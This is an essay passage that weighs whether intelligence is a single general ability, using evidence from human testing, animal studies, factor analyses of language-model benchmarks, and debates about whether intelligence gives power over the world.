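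This evidence refutes none of the four theories, though it makes Thomson's original version look the weakest as an account of how the mind works. According to all four, a broad enough battery gives each person a general score, a different battery would give nearly the same score, and the score predicts how well the person will do on mental tests they haven't yet taken. The score also predicts some things outside testing. We don't know whether the general factor is also a cause, because no one has yet found an intervention that reliably raises performance on every kind of test at once.

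## Do animals and AI systems also vary along one dimension?

If intelligence is a property of minds in general, signs of it should appear outside our species. The general factor in human test scores might only reflect how human genes, families and schools happen to vary. A similar factor in mice, monkeys or computer programs would make that less likely, unless it arose for an unrelated reason.

### Differences within and between animal species

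Researchers can test whether mice that learn one task quickly also learn others quickly, and whether species that do well at one task also do well at others. The two comparisons can give different answers. An infection in early life might make some mice worse at every task without explaining why apes solve more problems than mice. Brain size might explain much of the difference between apes and mice, yet vary too little among mice to explain why some learn faster than others. Yudkowsky's argument is about species, so a general factor among mice supports it only indirectly.

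**Mice and other animals.** In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigation, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their performance. This sounds like a lot, but a first component always accounts for something. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, its share of the variation is

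(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

Five unrelated tests would therefore give at least 20%, and 38% requires an average correlation of only a little over 0.2.

Judith Burkart and two colleagues reviewed research of this kind in 2017 and concluded that the evidence for general intelligence was good in rodents and growing in primates. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues were less convinced. They collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different mental tests and found an average of 0.185. But five tests that correlated this weakly would have a first component that explains 35% of the variance, close to Matzel's figure. The two teams therefore disagree less about the data than about whether to call such a weak pattern "general intelligence".

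The true correlations could be higher, because animal tests are noisy. If half the variation in every score were luck, abilities that really correlated at 0.37 would appear to correlate at 0.185. The true correlations could also be lower, because a nervous mouse may do badly in every maze, whatever its ability to learn.

The method of analysis also matters. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no single general factor in either group. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave much the same tests to 99 chimpanzees, used the first principal component as a general score, and estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half the variation in that score. This is evidence that something heritable affects the scores but, as with people, doesn't show that there is a general ability.

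Mice also allow experiments that would be hard to do with people. In 2010 Kenneth Light, Matzel and colleagues trained the working memory of mice, and the trained mice did better on average across five learning tasks. Trials of memory training in people have mostly failed to produce such broad gains. If other laboratories can repeat the result, it will be better evidence of a common cause than correlations alone.

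In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many experiments on primates and found that some genera did better than others across different kinds of test, with great apes at the top. A year later they reported that absolute brain size predicted a genus's standing better than brain size relative to body size. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) used observations instead of experiments, counting published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and getting at hidden food in 62 primate species. One component accounted for over 65% of the variation, even after they corrected for scientists watching some species more than others.

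These comparisons fit Yudkowsky's argument better than the mouse studies do, because they show whole species doing better or worse at many things at once. But the great apes inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, so their success may be closer to one independent case than to several.

### Halina's case for several kinds of intelligence

In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina argues that researchers should stop trying to rank animals by intelligence. She thinks the word is useful as an umbrella term but too vague for detailed scientific work.

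One of her examples is Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow that hides thousands of seeds for the winter. It has an excellent memory for places, but it is no better than other members of the crow family, and sometimes worse, at remembering colours or where other birds have hidden food. Great-tailed grackles are another example. The more flexible grackles were not better or faster at solving problems, even though many researchers treat flexible behaviour as the core of intelligence.

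Halina also argues that more of an ability isn't always better. A woman known as AJ remembers every day of several decades in detail and finds it exhausting, and people with this condition often have trouble paying attention to the present. Children do better than adults on some problems because they are more willing to try an unfamiliar explanation. Adults prefer what has worked before, which is less risky but can leave them with a second-best solution. Halina thinks intelligent behaviour requires balancing such trade-offs, and that the right balance depends on the animal's history and surroundings.

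The nutcracker doesn't refute a general factor, since Spearman's model also includes abilities specific to one kind of task. AJ's case shows only that more memory can be harmful. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many situations, a memory that gets in the way doesn't add to it. The trade-off between exploring and relying on experience is a better argument, because no animal can be best in every environment, but one species could still beat another in nearly all of them. The grackles are the hardest example to reconcile with the view that intelligence is one thing, because two abilities that should go together on that view didn't, at least in this species.

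### A general factor in language models

Researchers can also treat AI models like people taking a battery of tests. The tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with an agreed way of marking them.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who tested mutualism against g, published an analysis of this kind in 2024. According to Krakauer, it covered 591 language models on 12 benchmarks, and a leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks seemed to measure acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of ability to solve new problems. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in 2023, but in a sample of only 29 models.

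Later studies have mostly found one factor that is much larger than the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A standard statistical check supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 models and 19 groups of problems, such as logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different groups was 0.64.

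| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% with the trend over time removed |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62%, or 49% with model size removed |

These shares match or exceed the 40 to 60% typical of human tests. But the models in such samples range from small free programs to the largest commercial systems, a much wider spread of ability than in a group of healthy adults, and a wider spread makes every correlation stronger. The share also depends on the number of tests. With an average correlation of 0.3, the first component would account for 48% of the variation in four tests but 34% in twenty.

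The research organisation Epoch AI compared models' scores on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If models had largely separate abilities for each subject, the gap should be much wider.

Epoch also publishes an index that gives each model a single number. The index can't be evidence that models vary along one dimension, because its method begins by placing every model and benchmark on one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. Epoch looked for further dimensions in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found a large general component and a much smaller second one of borderline statistical significance. Models high on the second component, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at tasks that require them to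 act over many steps and bad at tasks involving images, and perhaps at mathematics.

### Did the general factor weaken as reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers change how they build models. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed each period separately on four benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

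| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when every laboratory used the same method, training larger models on more data. He thinks it weakened as laboratories specialised and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

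The last figure, 64%, is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for a statistical test. He also shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, so that any link between the benchmarks was accidental. In one shuffle out of twenty, the first component still reached about 64%. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The result is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

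His evidence for an earlier decline is better. On five benchmarks, with graduate-level science added, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that this can't be due to later models being better at everything, since each period lasted only a few months, but the second period lasted a year. The share may also have fallen because average performance rose from 59% to 80%, which put many scores nearer the maximum and left them less room to differ.

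Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and some noise, and the standard deviation of ability is three times that of the noise. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the first component of five benchmarks accounts for 92% of the variation. If the standard deviation of ability halves and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the first component to 75%. This fall is almost the same size as the one Krakauer found, even though the structure of the models' abilities hasn't changed. The percentages alone therefore can't establish his claim about specialisation, though it may still be true.

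After he removed the general component from the scores, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. He took this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but five benchmarks with nearly equal loadings would average about −0.25 anyway, because removing the component forces each model's five leftover scores to add up to roughly zero. If one is high, the others must be low on average. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This suggests that there are some narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in human tests.

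Krakauer attaches most importance to a change in what the general factor consists of. When he added the model DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark analysis, the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, far more than it ever did on the four-benchmark battery. The change is still small, since the old and new benchmark weights had a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical.

### Four reasons why scores might rise together

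A common factor across models can have causes that are quite different from a general ability to solve problems.

**Later models tend to be better at everything**, because developers build each one to improve on the last. In a sample covering several years, the oldest models will be near the bottom of every list and the newest near the top. Epoch AI warns that this will strengthen correlations between benchmarks that span long periods and have few results. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend accounts for some of the general factor but not most of it. Progress has not been steady, though, so a straight line may leave part of the trend in place.

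Differences in training data can make many skills vary together across models. A large collection of internet text contains mathematics, law and programming, so a developer who gathers more text, or removes more rubbish from it, can improve many separate skills at once. This resembles Thomson's sampling model. Training data couldn't explain differences between models that all learned from exactly the same text.

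**Developers prepare for known benchmarks.** Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data. Laboratories also choose training methods partly by their benchmark results. A laboratory that works hard on one famous benchmark probably works hard on the others too, so its models may do well on all of them without being equally good at new problems.

Models differ in size, which is the number of adjustable values, called parameters, that they contain. Kearns used size alone to predict each score, then examined the differences between the predicted and actual scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 for the scores to 0.48 for these differences. The first component's share of the variation, calculated from Kearns's figures, fell from 62% to 49%.

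Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is "illusory" and best explained as a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In a model that included size and allowed for guessing and for scores levelling off near the maximum, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a model with the same allowances and without size gave almost the same
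 figures (41%, 37% and 14%). So the factor split mainly because the analysis allowed for guessing and levelling off, not because it included size.

The three factors also seem related. The first appears in fairly small models and helps with tasks such as counting objects. The second appears in larger models and helps with logic and sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and helps with tracking many changes. A single ability could produce a similar pattern if the tasks came in three levels of difficulty.

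Even if size explained the whole factor, that wouldn't make the factor an illusion, just as a fever is still real when an infection explains it. If larger networks are better at learning almost anything, then size is a cause of general ability, as brain size may be in primates. Leaked test questions, by contrast, raise scores without raising the ability the scores are supposed to measure. Researchers should therefore remove the effect of leaked questions before they look for a general factor, but removing the effect of size may remove part of the factor itself.

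### How an experiment could separate the causes

The best available analysis of existing models would use only those released within a few months of each other. It would include one model from each developer, because many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals and so don't count as separate cases. The tests would have to be new, private, and hard enough that no model came close to full marks. But perhaps twenty models would qualify, which is too few to distinguish one factor from three.

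Researchers can do better by training models themselves, which nobody can do with people:

1. Train several hundred small models from scratch, varying the number of parameters, the amount of text and the mix of subjects independently of each other.
2. Have people who know nothing about the training write the tests afterwards.
3. Compare models of the same size that learned from the same amount of text. If general ability is only a broad supply of text, models with more mathematics and less law should be better at mathematics and worse at law, and the general factor should be weak.
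4. Give some models extra training in one subject, and give others the same amount of extra training on random material. Check whether the first group also improves in subjects that the training didn't cover.

The fourth step is the most important, because researchers change one skill and look for effects on others. If practice in programming improved chess and medical diagnosis, that would be evidence of a general ability. If it improved only programming, separate skills would be the better explanation, even if the models' scores had correlated at 0.9 beforehand. The result might differ between large and small models, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes.

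### How much do uneven abilities count against unity?

Language models can solve very hard mathematical problems and still fail at things that people find trivial. This is compatible with a general factor that explains 75% of the variance.

Like g in humans, the general factor in AI models reflects only how the models differ from one another. If every model scored around 90% on vocabulary and around 10% on reading a clock face, the gap between the two scores would not affect the factor. The factor depends on whether the models that are slightly better at one task are also slightly better at the other.

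Even when the general factor is large, a model can do unusually well or badly on particular tests. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a typical test's scores, the remaining variation has a standard deviation half that of the scores. A model of exactly average general ability would then score at least one full standard deviation above or below average on about one test in twenty.

Haznitrama and colleagues examined uneven abilities by adapting three tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the test taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In another, they search boxes for hidden tokens without going back to boxes they have ruled out. In the third, they sort cards by a rule they have to infer, which changes without warning. Ten models, most of them from 2025, did better when the problems came as text than as pictures. People did better with pictures on the pattern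 puzzles. They solved 81% of the picture versions in an earlier study, while a group of nine people solved about 44% of the written ones.

The researchers think that in the box search, people mainly have trouble remembering what they have seen, while models have trouble using information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with text that added no information about the state of the search. This suggests GPT-5 could do the reasoning but had trouble reading the picture. A person with poor eyesight would have a similar profile, and nobody would take that as evidence against general intelligence.

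Failures count more against the unity of intelligence when the model can read the problem. Kearns cites several studies in which models' results changed a great deal after researchers reworded a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem. Someone who understands arithmetic can do a sum about Anna as easily as the same sum about Tom, so a model that can't has probably learned something narrower than its score suggests. Such failures are evidence that the model lacks a general ability to do arithmetic. They are weaker evidence against the unity of intelligence, because a believer in unity can say that the model is less intelligent than its benchmark scores imply. That reply is reasonable only if the believer also expects the failures to become rarer in all subjects as models improve, and would give up the belief in unity if they didn't.

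Dhar and colleagues suggest including unevenness in the measure. They plot how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at some trivial ones. The first is more general by their definition, because its successes are less scattered. But their formula works only for comparing systems of similar ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores 1.22 for generality, while one that does the same up to difficulty 10 scores only 0.11.

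The measure also needs a scale of difficulty, but different things are hard for people and for models. In the experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the only models for which roughly the same versions of the tests were hard as for people. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative. A model that looks erratic on a human scale of difficulty might look regular on a scale based on what is hard for models.

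So uneven abilities are good evidence that people and models have different strengths, and that no single number can compare them fairly on every task. They are weaker evidence against intelligence being one dimension, because that depends on whether abilities improve together. The LeCun–Hassabis dispute is partly about this distinction, since a system can be general in what it can learn and still be much better at some things than others.

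### Does a shared pattern mean a shared mechanism?

People, mice and language models could each vary mainly along one dimension without having anything in common inside. Shalizi's cars also had one leading factor, roughly their size. In people, the general factor may come from genes that affect many parts of the brain, and in models, from how much computing power a developer can afford. These causes would be different even if the factor explained the same percentage of the variation in both.

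Language models are also not an independent check as Perrin's different methods were, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. If people who write well about physics also tend to write well about mathematics, a model could pick up the two skills together by imitation, and the general factor in models might be partly a copy of the one in people. Imitation of human writing couldn't explain a general factor in animals, but common descent might. A general factor among octopuses would be harder to explain by common descent than one among chimpanzees, because the ancestors of octopuses and humans separated about 600 million years ago.

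Halina recommends comparing two systems' mistakes to find out whether they use the same mechanism, a method that the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues call signature testing. A problem may have only one right answer, but there are many ways to get it wrong, so two systems that work in the same way should make the same kinds of error. By this standard, most of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested don't work as people do. The two exceptions, which found the same versions difficult as people did, are harder to interpret because the comparison included only eleven people and different mechanisms can have trouble with the same task. A functionalist would add that systems can share an ability without sharing a mechanism.

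## Does intelligence give control over the world, or do knowledge and institutions?

The power claim is that intelligence makes a substantial difference outside tests. This would not follow even if a single ability explained success on every kind of test. The main evidence for the claim is how much control humans have over the world.

### One species and many differences

Yudkowsky's central argument in the essay is that intelligence, not natural weapons, gives humans far more control over their surroundings than any other species has. If so, a more intelligent system could have still more control.

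The argument rests on one case, that of human ancestors, who had free hands, language, long childhoods and a habit of working in large groups as well as intelligence. Their descendants inherited all of these together. No other living species has the intelligence without the hands and language, so we can't see how much control over the world intelligence would have given our ancestors without them.

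Other large-brained animals provide only a little evidence about whether intelligence gives control over the world. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a person's, yet elephants build nothing. But an elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours, so elephants may be less intelligent. Dolphins also have large brains, but they have no hands and can't make fire underwater.

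Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and steam engines are about 300 years old. For most of our history, humans were just another large mammal. Our brains can't have improved enough since 1700 to explain how we went from sailing ships to Moon rockets. But knowledge grew enormously over that time, and so did the number of people adding to it.

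A constant cause can have a growing effect if its results accumulate, as steady saving produces a growing bank balance. So the timing doesn't rule out intelligence as the cause, but it suggests that intelligence works slowly, through what people hand on to each other.

### What toddlers do better than apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues think humans differ from apes mainly in a specialised skill for learning from others, which appears early in life and which children then use to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

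*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of it in which 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans attempted sixteen tasks. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, or working out from a rattle which cup held it. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, or inferring from a failed attempt what a person was trying to do. The table shows how often each group succeeded.

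| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the chimpanzees by the same amount on every kind of task. Instead, they did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and much better on social ones.

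But the contrast between physical and social skills is less sharp than it looks, because the averages depend heavily on two of the tasks. On the tasks about causes, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 65%. One of these was the stick task, which gave each participant a single try. Without it, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Copying consisted of only three tries but counts for a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

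Herrmann and colleagues noticed part of this. They say humans may be distinctive in their grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be much closer to a general ability.

The prediction that children would lead by the same amount on every task is also too strict, because a general ability may help more with some tasks than others. A gifted mathematician may be no better than her neighbours at counting change. The apes also had an advantage in age, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The study is good evidence that children learn from others unusually well before they go to school, but weak evidence that they have no broader advantage.

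### Stranded explorers and a wheel on a track

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, asks how well intelligent people survive without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern, and the explorers worked out how to gather and grind it themselves. They ate large amounts but kept getting weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Henrich thinks the explorers missed the steps in the local method that make it safe. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

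Historians still disagree about how much nardoo, rather than hunger, was to blame. But Henrich gives other examples, including the men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition, who died in the 1840s in a region where Inuit families raised children.

These stories show that survival can depend on knowledge, and that clever people can't always work it out for themselves in time. They don't show that intelligence has little effect, because the explorers were presumably about as intelligent as the local people, and a comparison can't reveal what intelligence does if intelligence hardly varies.

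Other researchers have asked whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave students a wheel that rolled down a sloping track and had a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain. Afterwards, the researchers showed each student pairs of wheels and asked which would be quicker. Students late in the chain were no better at this than those who started it.

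In other chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't produce faster wheels. Speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and on where the wheel's balance point is when it starts to roll. Most theories covered only one of these, and the students who inherited them tended to neglect the other.

This is good evidence that a group can end up with a better tool than its members understand. But the wheel had only four weights to move, and each try took little effort and gave an exact score. Trial and error works well in those conditions. The engineers who sent people to the Moon couldn't find a working design by launching many crews and copying the flights that succeeded, so they had to predict what a rocket would do before they flew it.

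### Why apes don't have a culture like ours

A realist can reply that culture depends on mental abilities that other species lack. Some apes have lived in human homes, where they could learn from people. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their infant son Donald for nine months. Gua learned to use a spoon and obeyed many spoken requests, at first more reliably than Donald did. She never learned to speak, while Donald began to copy her food calls. An ape's vocal tract partly explains why Gua never spoke, but no chimpanzee raised by people has learned to farm or work metal either.

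A small difference in how well a species learns from its elders can have very large effects. Suppose two species each invent five useful techniques per generation. In one, half of all techniques are lost before the next generation learns them, and in the other, only 1% are. The stock stops growing when losses equal inventions:

- With a loss of 50%, it levels off at 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 techniques, and nearly gets there in four generations.
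- With a loss of 1%, it levels off at 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 techniques, and takes about 69 generations to get even halfway.

Neither species is better at inventing. An observer comparing them after one generation would see little difference and have no reason to expect one to eventually know fifty times as much as the other. This could explain why humans had large brains for so long before they had much control over anything.

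Whether people forget a skill also depends on things outside any one person's brain, such as writing, schools and how many people can teach it. Henrich argues that people in Tasmania lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland, because too few people remained to pass on difficult skills. Some archaeologists dispute the evidence. If he is right, people with the same kind of brain can maintain more or less technology depending on the size of their community.

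So the realist is right that human culture needs human minds. But the ability that matters most may be learning faithfully from others, which is very different from Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as a power to "find a road to the seemingly impossible". A defender of the power claim has to decide whether copying a recipe well counts as intelligence. If it does, the case for the claim is strong, but individual problem-solving explains less of the power.

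### Do people with higher test scores have more control over their lives?

Comparisons between people avoid some of these difficulties, because everyone has hands, language and access to much the same culture. Researchers have mostly studied work and money.

**Job performance.** For many years, psychologists cited a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the correlation between general mental ability and performance at work at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, below the 0.42 they gave for structured interviews. By the new estimate, test scores account for about 10% of the variation in performance, rather than about 26%.

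The change came mostly from a statistical correction. Employers who use a test hire the people who did well on it, so their employees' scores differ less than the applicants' did, which makes the correlation look weaker. Reviewers therefore raised the figure to estimate the correlation among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that many studies needed little correction, because the firms had tested existing employees. Some psychologists think the new estimate corrects too little. In 2024 Sackett and others analysed only studies from this century and got an even lower figure, about 0.22.

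In a 2007 review of studies that followed people for years, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze found that test scores correlated at about 0.56 with later education but only about 0.20 with income. These correlations don't show that ability is the cause, since prosperous parents can help their children with both test scores and careers.

The link between intelligence and pay may disappear among the highest earners. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But an American study of children who scored in the top 1% in mathematics found that the best of them later earned more doctorates and patents than the rest, so extra ability may help people make discoveries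 even if it doesn't help them get rich.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that writers on AI often confuse the two. He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He adds that powerful people depend on authority and on the cooperation of others, and that "the physicists are not running the world".

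We can keep the definition without calling Stalin a genius if we compare what people could achieve from an equal start. Stalin without an office or a party would have had far less control. An office is a resource, like money or tools, and a fair comparison of ability has to hold resources constant. But if we reply this way, we accept Patel's main point that a great deal of control comes from resources and not from the ability of the person who has them.

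Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones to argue that intelligence matters more for nations than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him. The example is good, but the statistical evidence for the general claim is much weaker. Although average test scores correlate strongly with national wealth, the samples for many countries are low-quality, and rich countries can afford the schools and nutrition that raise scores.

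### Why modest correlations don't settle the question

The correlation between ability and success depends on how much people differ in ability, as well as on how much ability affects success. Suppose each extra unit of ability adds one unit of success, and that luck, health and family connections together add variation in success with a standard deviation of 10.

| Standard deviation of ability | Correlation between ability and success |
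|---|---|
| 3 | 3 ÷ √(9 + 100) = 0.29 |
| 30 | 30 ÷ √(900 + 100) = 0.95 |

Ability has the same effect in both rows, but it seems almost unimportant in the first because the people are so alike. So even if the correlation among job applicants is about 0.3, intelligence could have an enormous effect when the gap is as large as the one between a person and a mouse.

It is equally compatible with extra intelligence having no further effect above a certain level. The calculation assumes that every unit of ability adds the same amount, and data from people can't show whether that holds far beyond the human range. The Swedish figures suggest a limit, at least for earnings. We have to study the effects of much larger differences in machines or in other species, which also differ in ways besides intelligence.

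### Narayanan and Kapoor on intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that people who ask how intelligent machines will become are asking about the wrong property. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The effects of AI depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment".
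2. Human power has grown because of technology, with little or no change in human biology.
3. AI is more technology, so people who use it gain power too.
4. So there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

They also say that intelligence is poorly defined and that we can't measure it on one scale across species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, answers with a parody about size. Size is also hard to define, because a long thin snake may be bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but nobody concludes that a machine can't be larger than a human.

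This answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't address steps 1 and 2. A critic can agree that people are smarter than mice and still think that people's power comes from technology.

Yudkowsky had already addressed the point about technology. In *The Power of Intelligence*, on MIRI's website, he ridicules people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". He adds that the first humans didn't find money lying around either, and that bees won't accept it for honey. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, likewise asks how people developed technology in the first place, if not with intelligence.

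They are right that step 2 doesn't remove intelligence from the explanation. If intelligence produced the technology and the technology produced the power, then intelligence was a cause of the power. But thousands of people developed guns over several centuries, and each of them started with what earlier people knew. A brilliant person facing a gun isn't helped by other people's having invented it. Yudkowsky's reply supports the power claim for a species with time to accumulate knowledge. It needs further argument to cover a single new mind, which might be able to use existing knowledge but would still need other people's tools, money or cooperation.

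*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that step 4 is true by construction, because any improvement in an AI system also counts as an improvement in the person who uses it. In chess, for example, Kasparov promoted matches between teams of one person and one computer after he lost to Deep Blue, and for years he argued that such teams could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the post, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. A person who always follows a chess program's advice is still at least as strong as the program, but no longer contributes anything.

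Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but deny that it will happen widely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits, as in chess, from limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. More computing power removes only the computational limits, so it won't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

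The forum post offers protein structure as a counterexample, because people's difficulty in predicting it was not just a matter of speed. AlphaFold was much more accurate than earlier methods. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. Its success required both a better method of finding patterns and the knowledge that institutions had collected.

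### Can AI out-persuade people?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Persuasion is a good test of the power claim, because a system without hands or money might get both by persuading people to help. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

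This result counts against the idea that trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. It doesn't refute the prediction outright, because giving to charity costs money but isn't clearly against the interests of someone who cares about the cause. Getting a donation in one conversation is also much easier than winning the lasting trust that Patel thinks power depends on. Still, fundraising changes what people do, so it is much better evidence of control over the world than a high score on a written test.

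### How bottlenecks limit what a skill can achieve

In software, by contrast, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

A bottleneck would explain most of the gap. Suppose a team spends 36 days of each 100-day release writing code and 64 deciding what to build, testing it and waiting for approval. A rise of 180% means it writes code 2.8 times as fast, so coding takes 13 days and the release takes 77. The team can then release 30% more often, which is the increase the researchers found.

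| What changes | Days per release | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | None |
| Coding becomes 2.8 times as fast | 77 | 30% |
| Coding takes no time at all | 64 | 56% |
| All work becomes 2.8 times as fast, except for 20 days of waiting | 49 | 106% |

Even an infinitely fast programmer would raise this team's output by only 56%. The split of 36 and 64 days is invented to fit the result, and there are other explanations. People may write more code than they need when it takes so little effort, so coding activity would exaggerate the gain. The flat downloads may reflect another limit, since users have only so much time to try new programs.

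The last row shows why the power of intelligence depends partly on whether it is one general ability. If AI improves at one skill at a time, the steps it can't yet do will hold back everything else. But bottlenecks matter much less if one general ability improves every step that requires thought, leaving only the time spent waiting. People who believe in a general ability should therefore expect the gap between coding and releases to shrink as models get better at design and testing.

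Narayanan and Kapoor think the waiting will remain important because the limits come from outside the system. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers had to show that each version was safe before it could gather more experience on real roads. AI Futures Project replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came partly from machines needing far more examples than people do. A more intelligent learner could get more from each experiment and need fewer. That is a good answer about driving, but some delays, such as the five years it takes to measure five-year survival in a medical trial, don't depend on how fast anyone learns.

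Such delays are probably shortest in AI research, where a company can test its own software without asking a regulator or customer for permission. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that intelligent machines could design still more intelligent ones. They would therefore face fewer obstacles in that work than in a hospital, although training runs still take time and computing power.

People can also remove a bottleneck by reorganising the work, as owners did when they finally rebuilt their factories around electric motors. In the example, the team cannot release more than five times as often while the 20 days of waiting remain, however intelligent it is. A more intelligent team might find a safe way to shorten the wait, but if a regulator or customer controls it, the team will need their agreement.

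## Must a real property have a simple theory?

Even if a single ability improved every step of a team's work, it might have no compact theory. Many real properties have none.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and physicists can prove exact theorems about it. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave. Biologists can explain very little without fitness, but they cannot write an equation that gives it in terms of simpler traits. Ngo thinks more effort would not produce one, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

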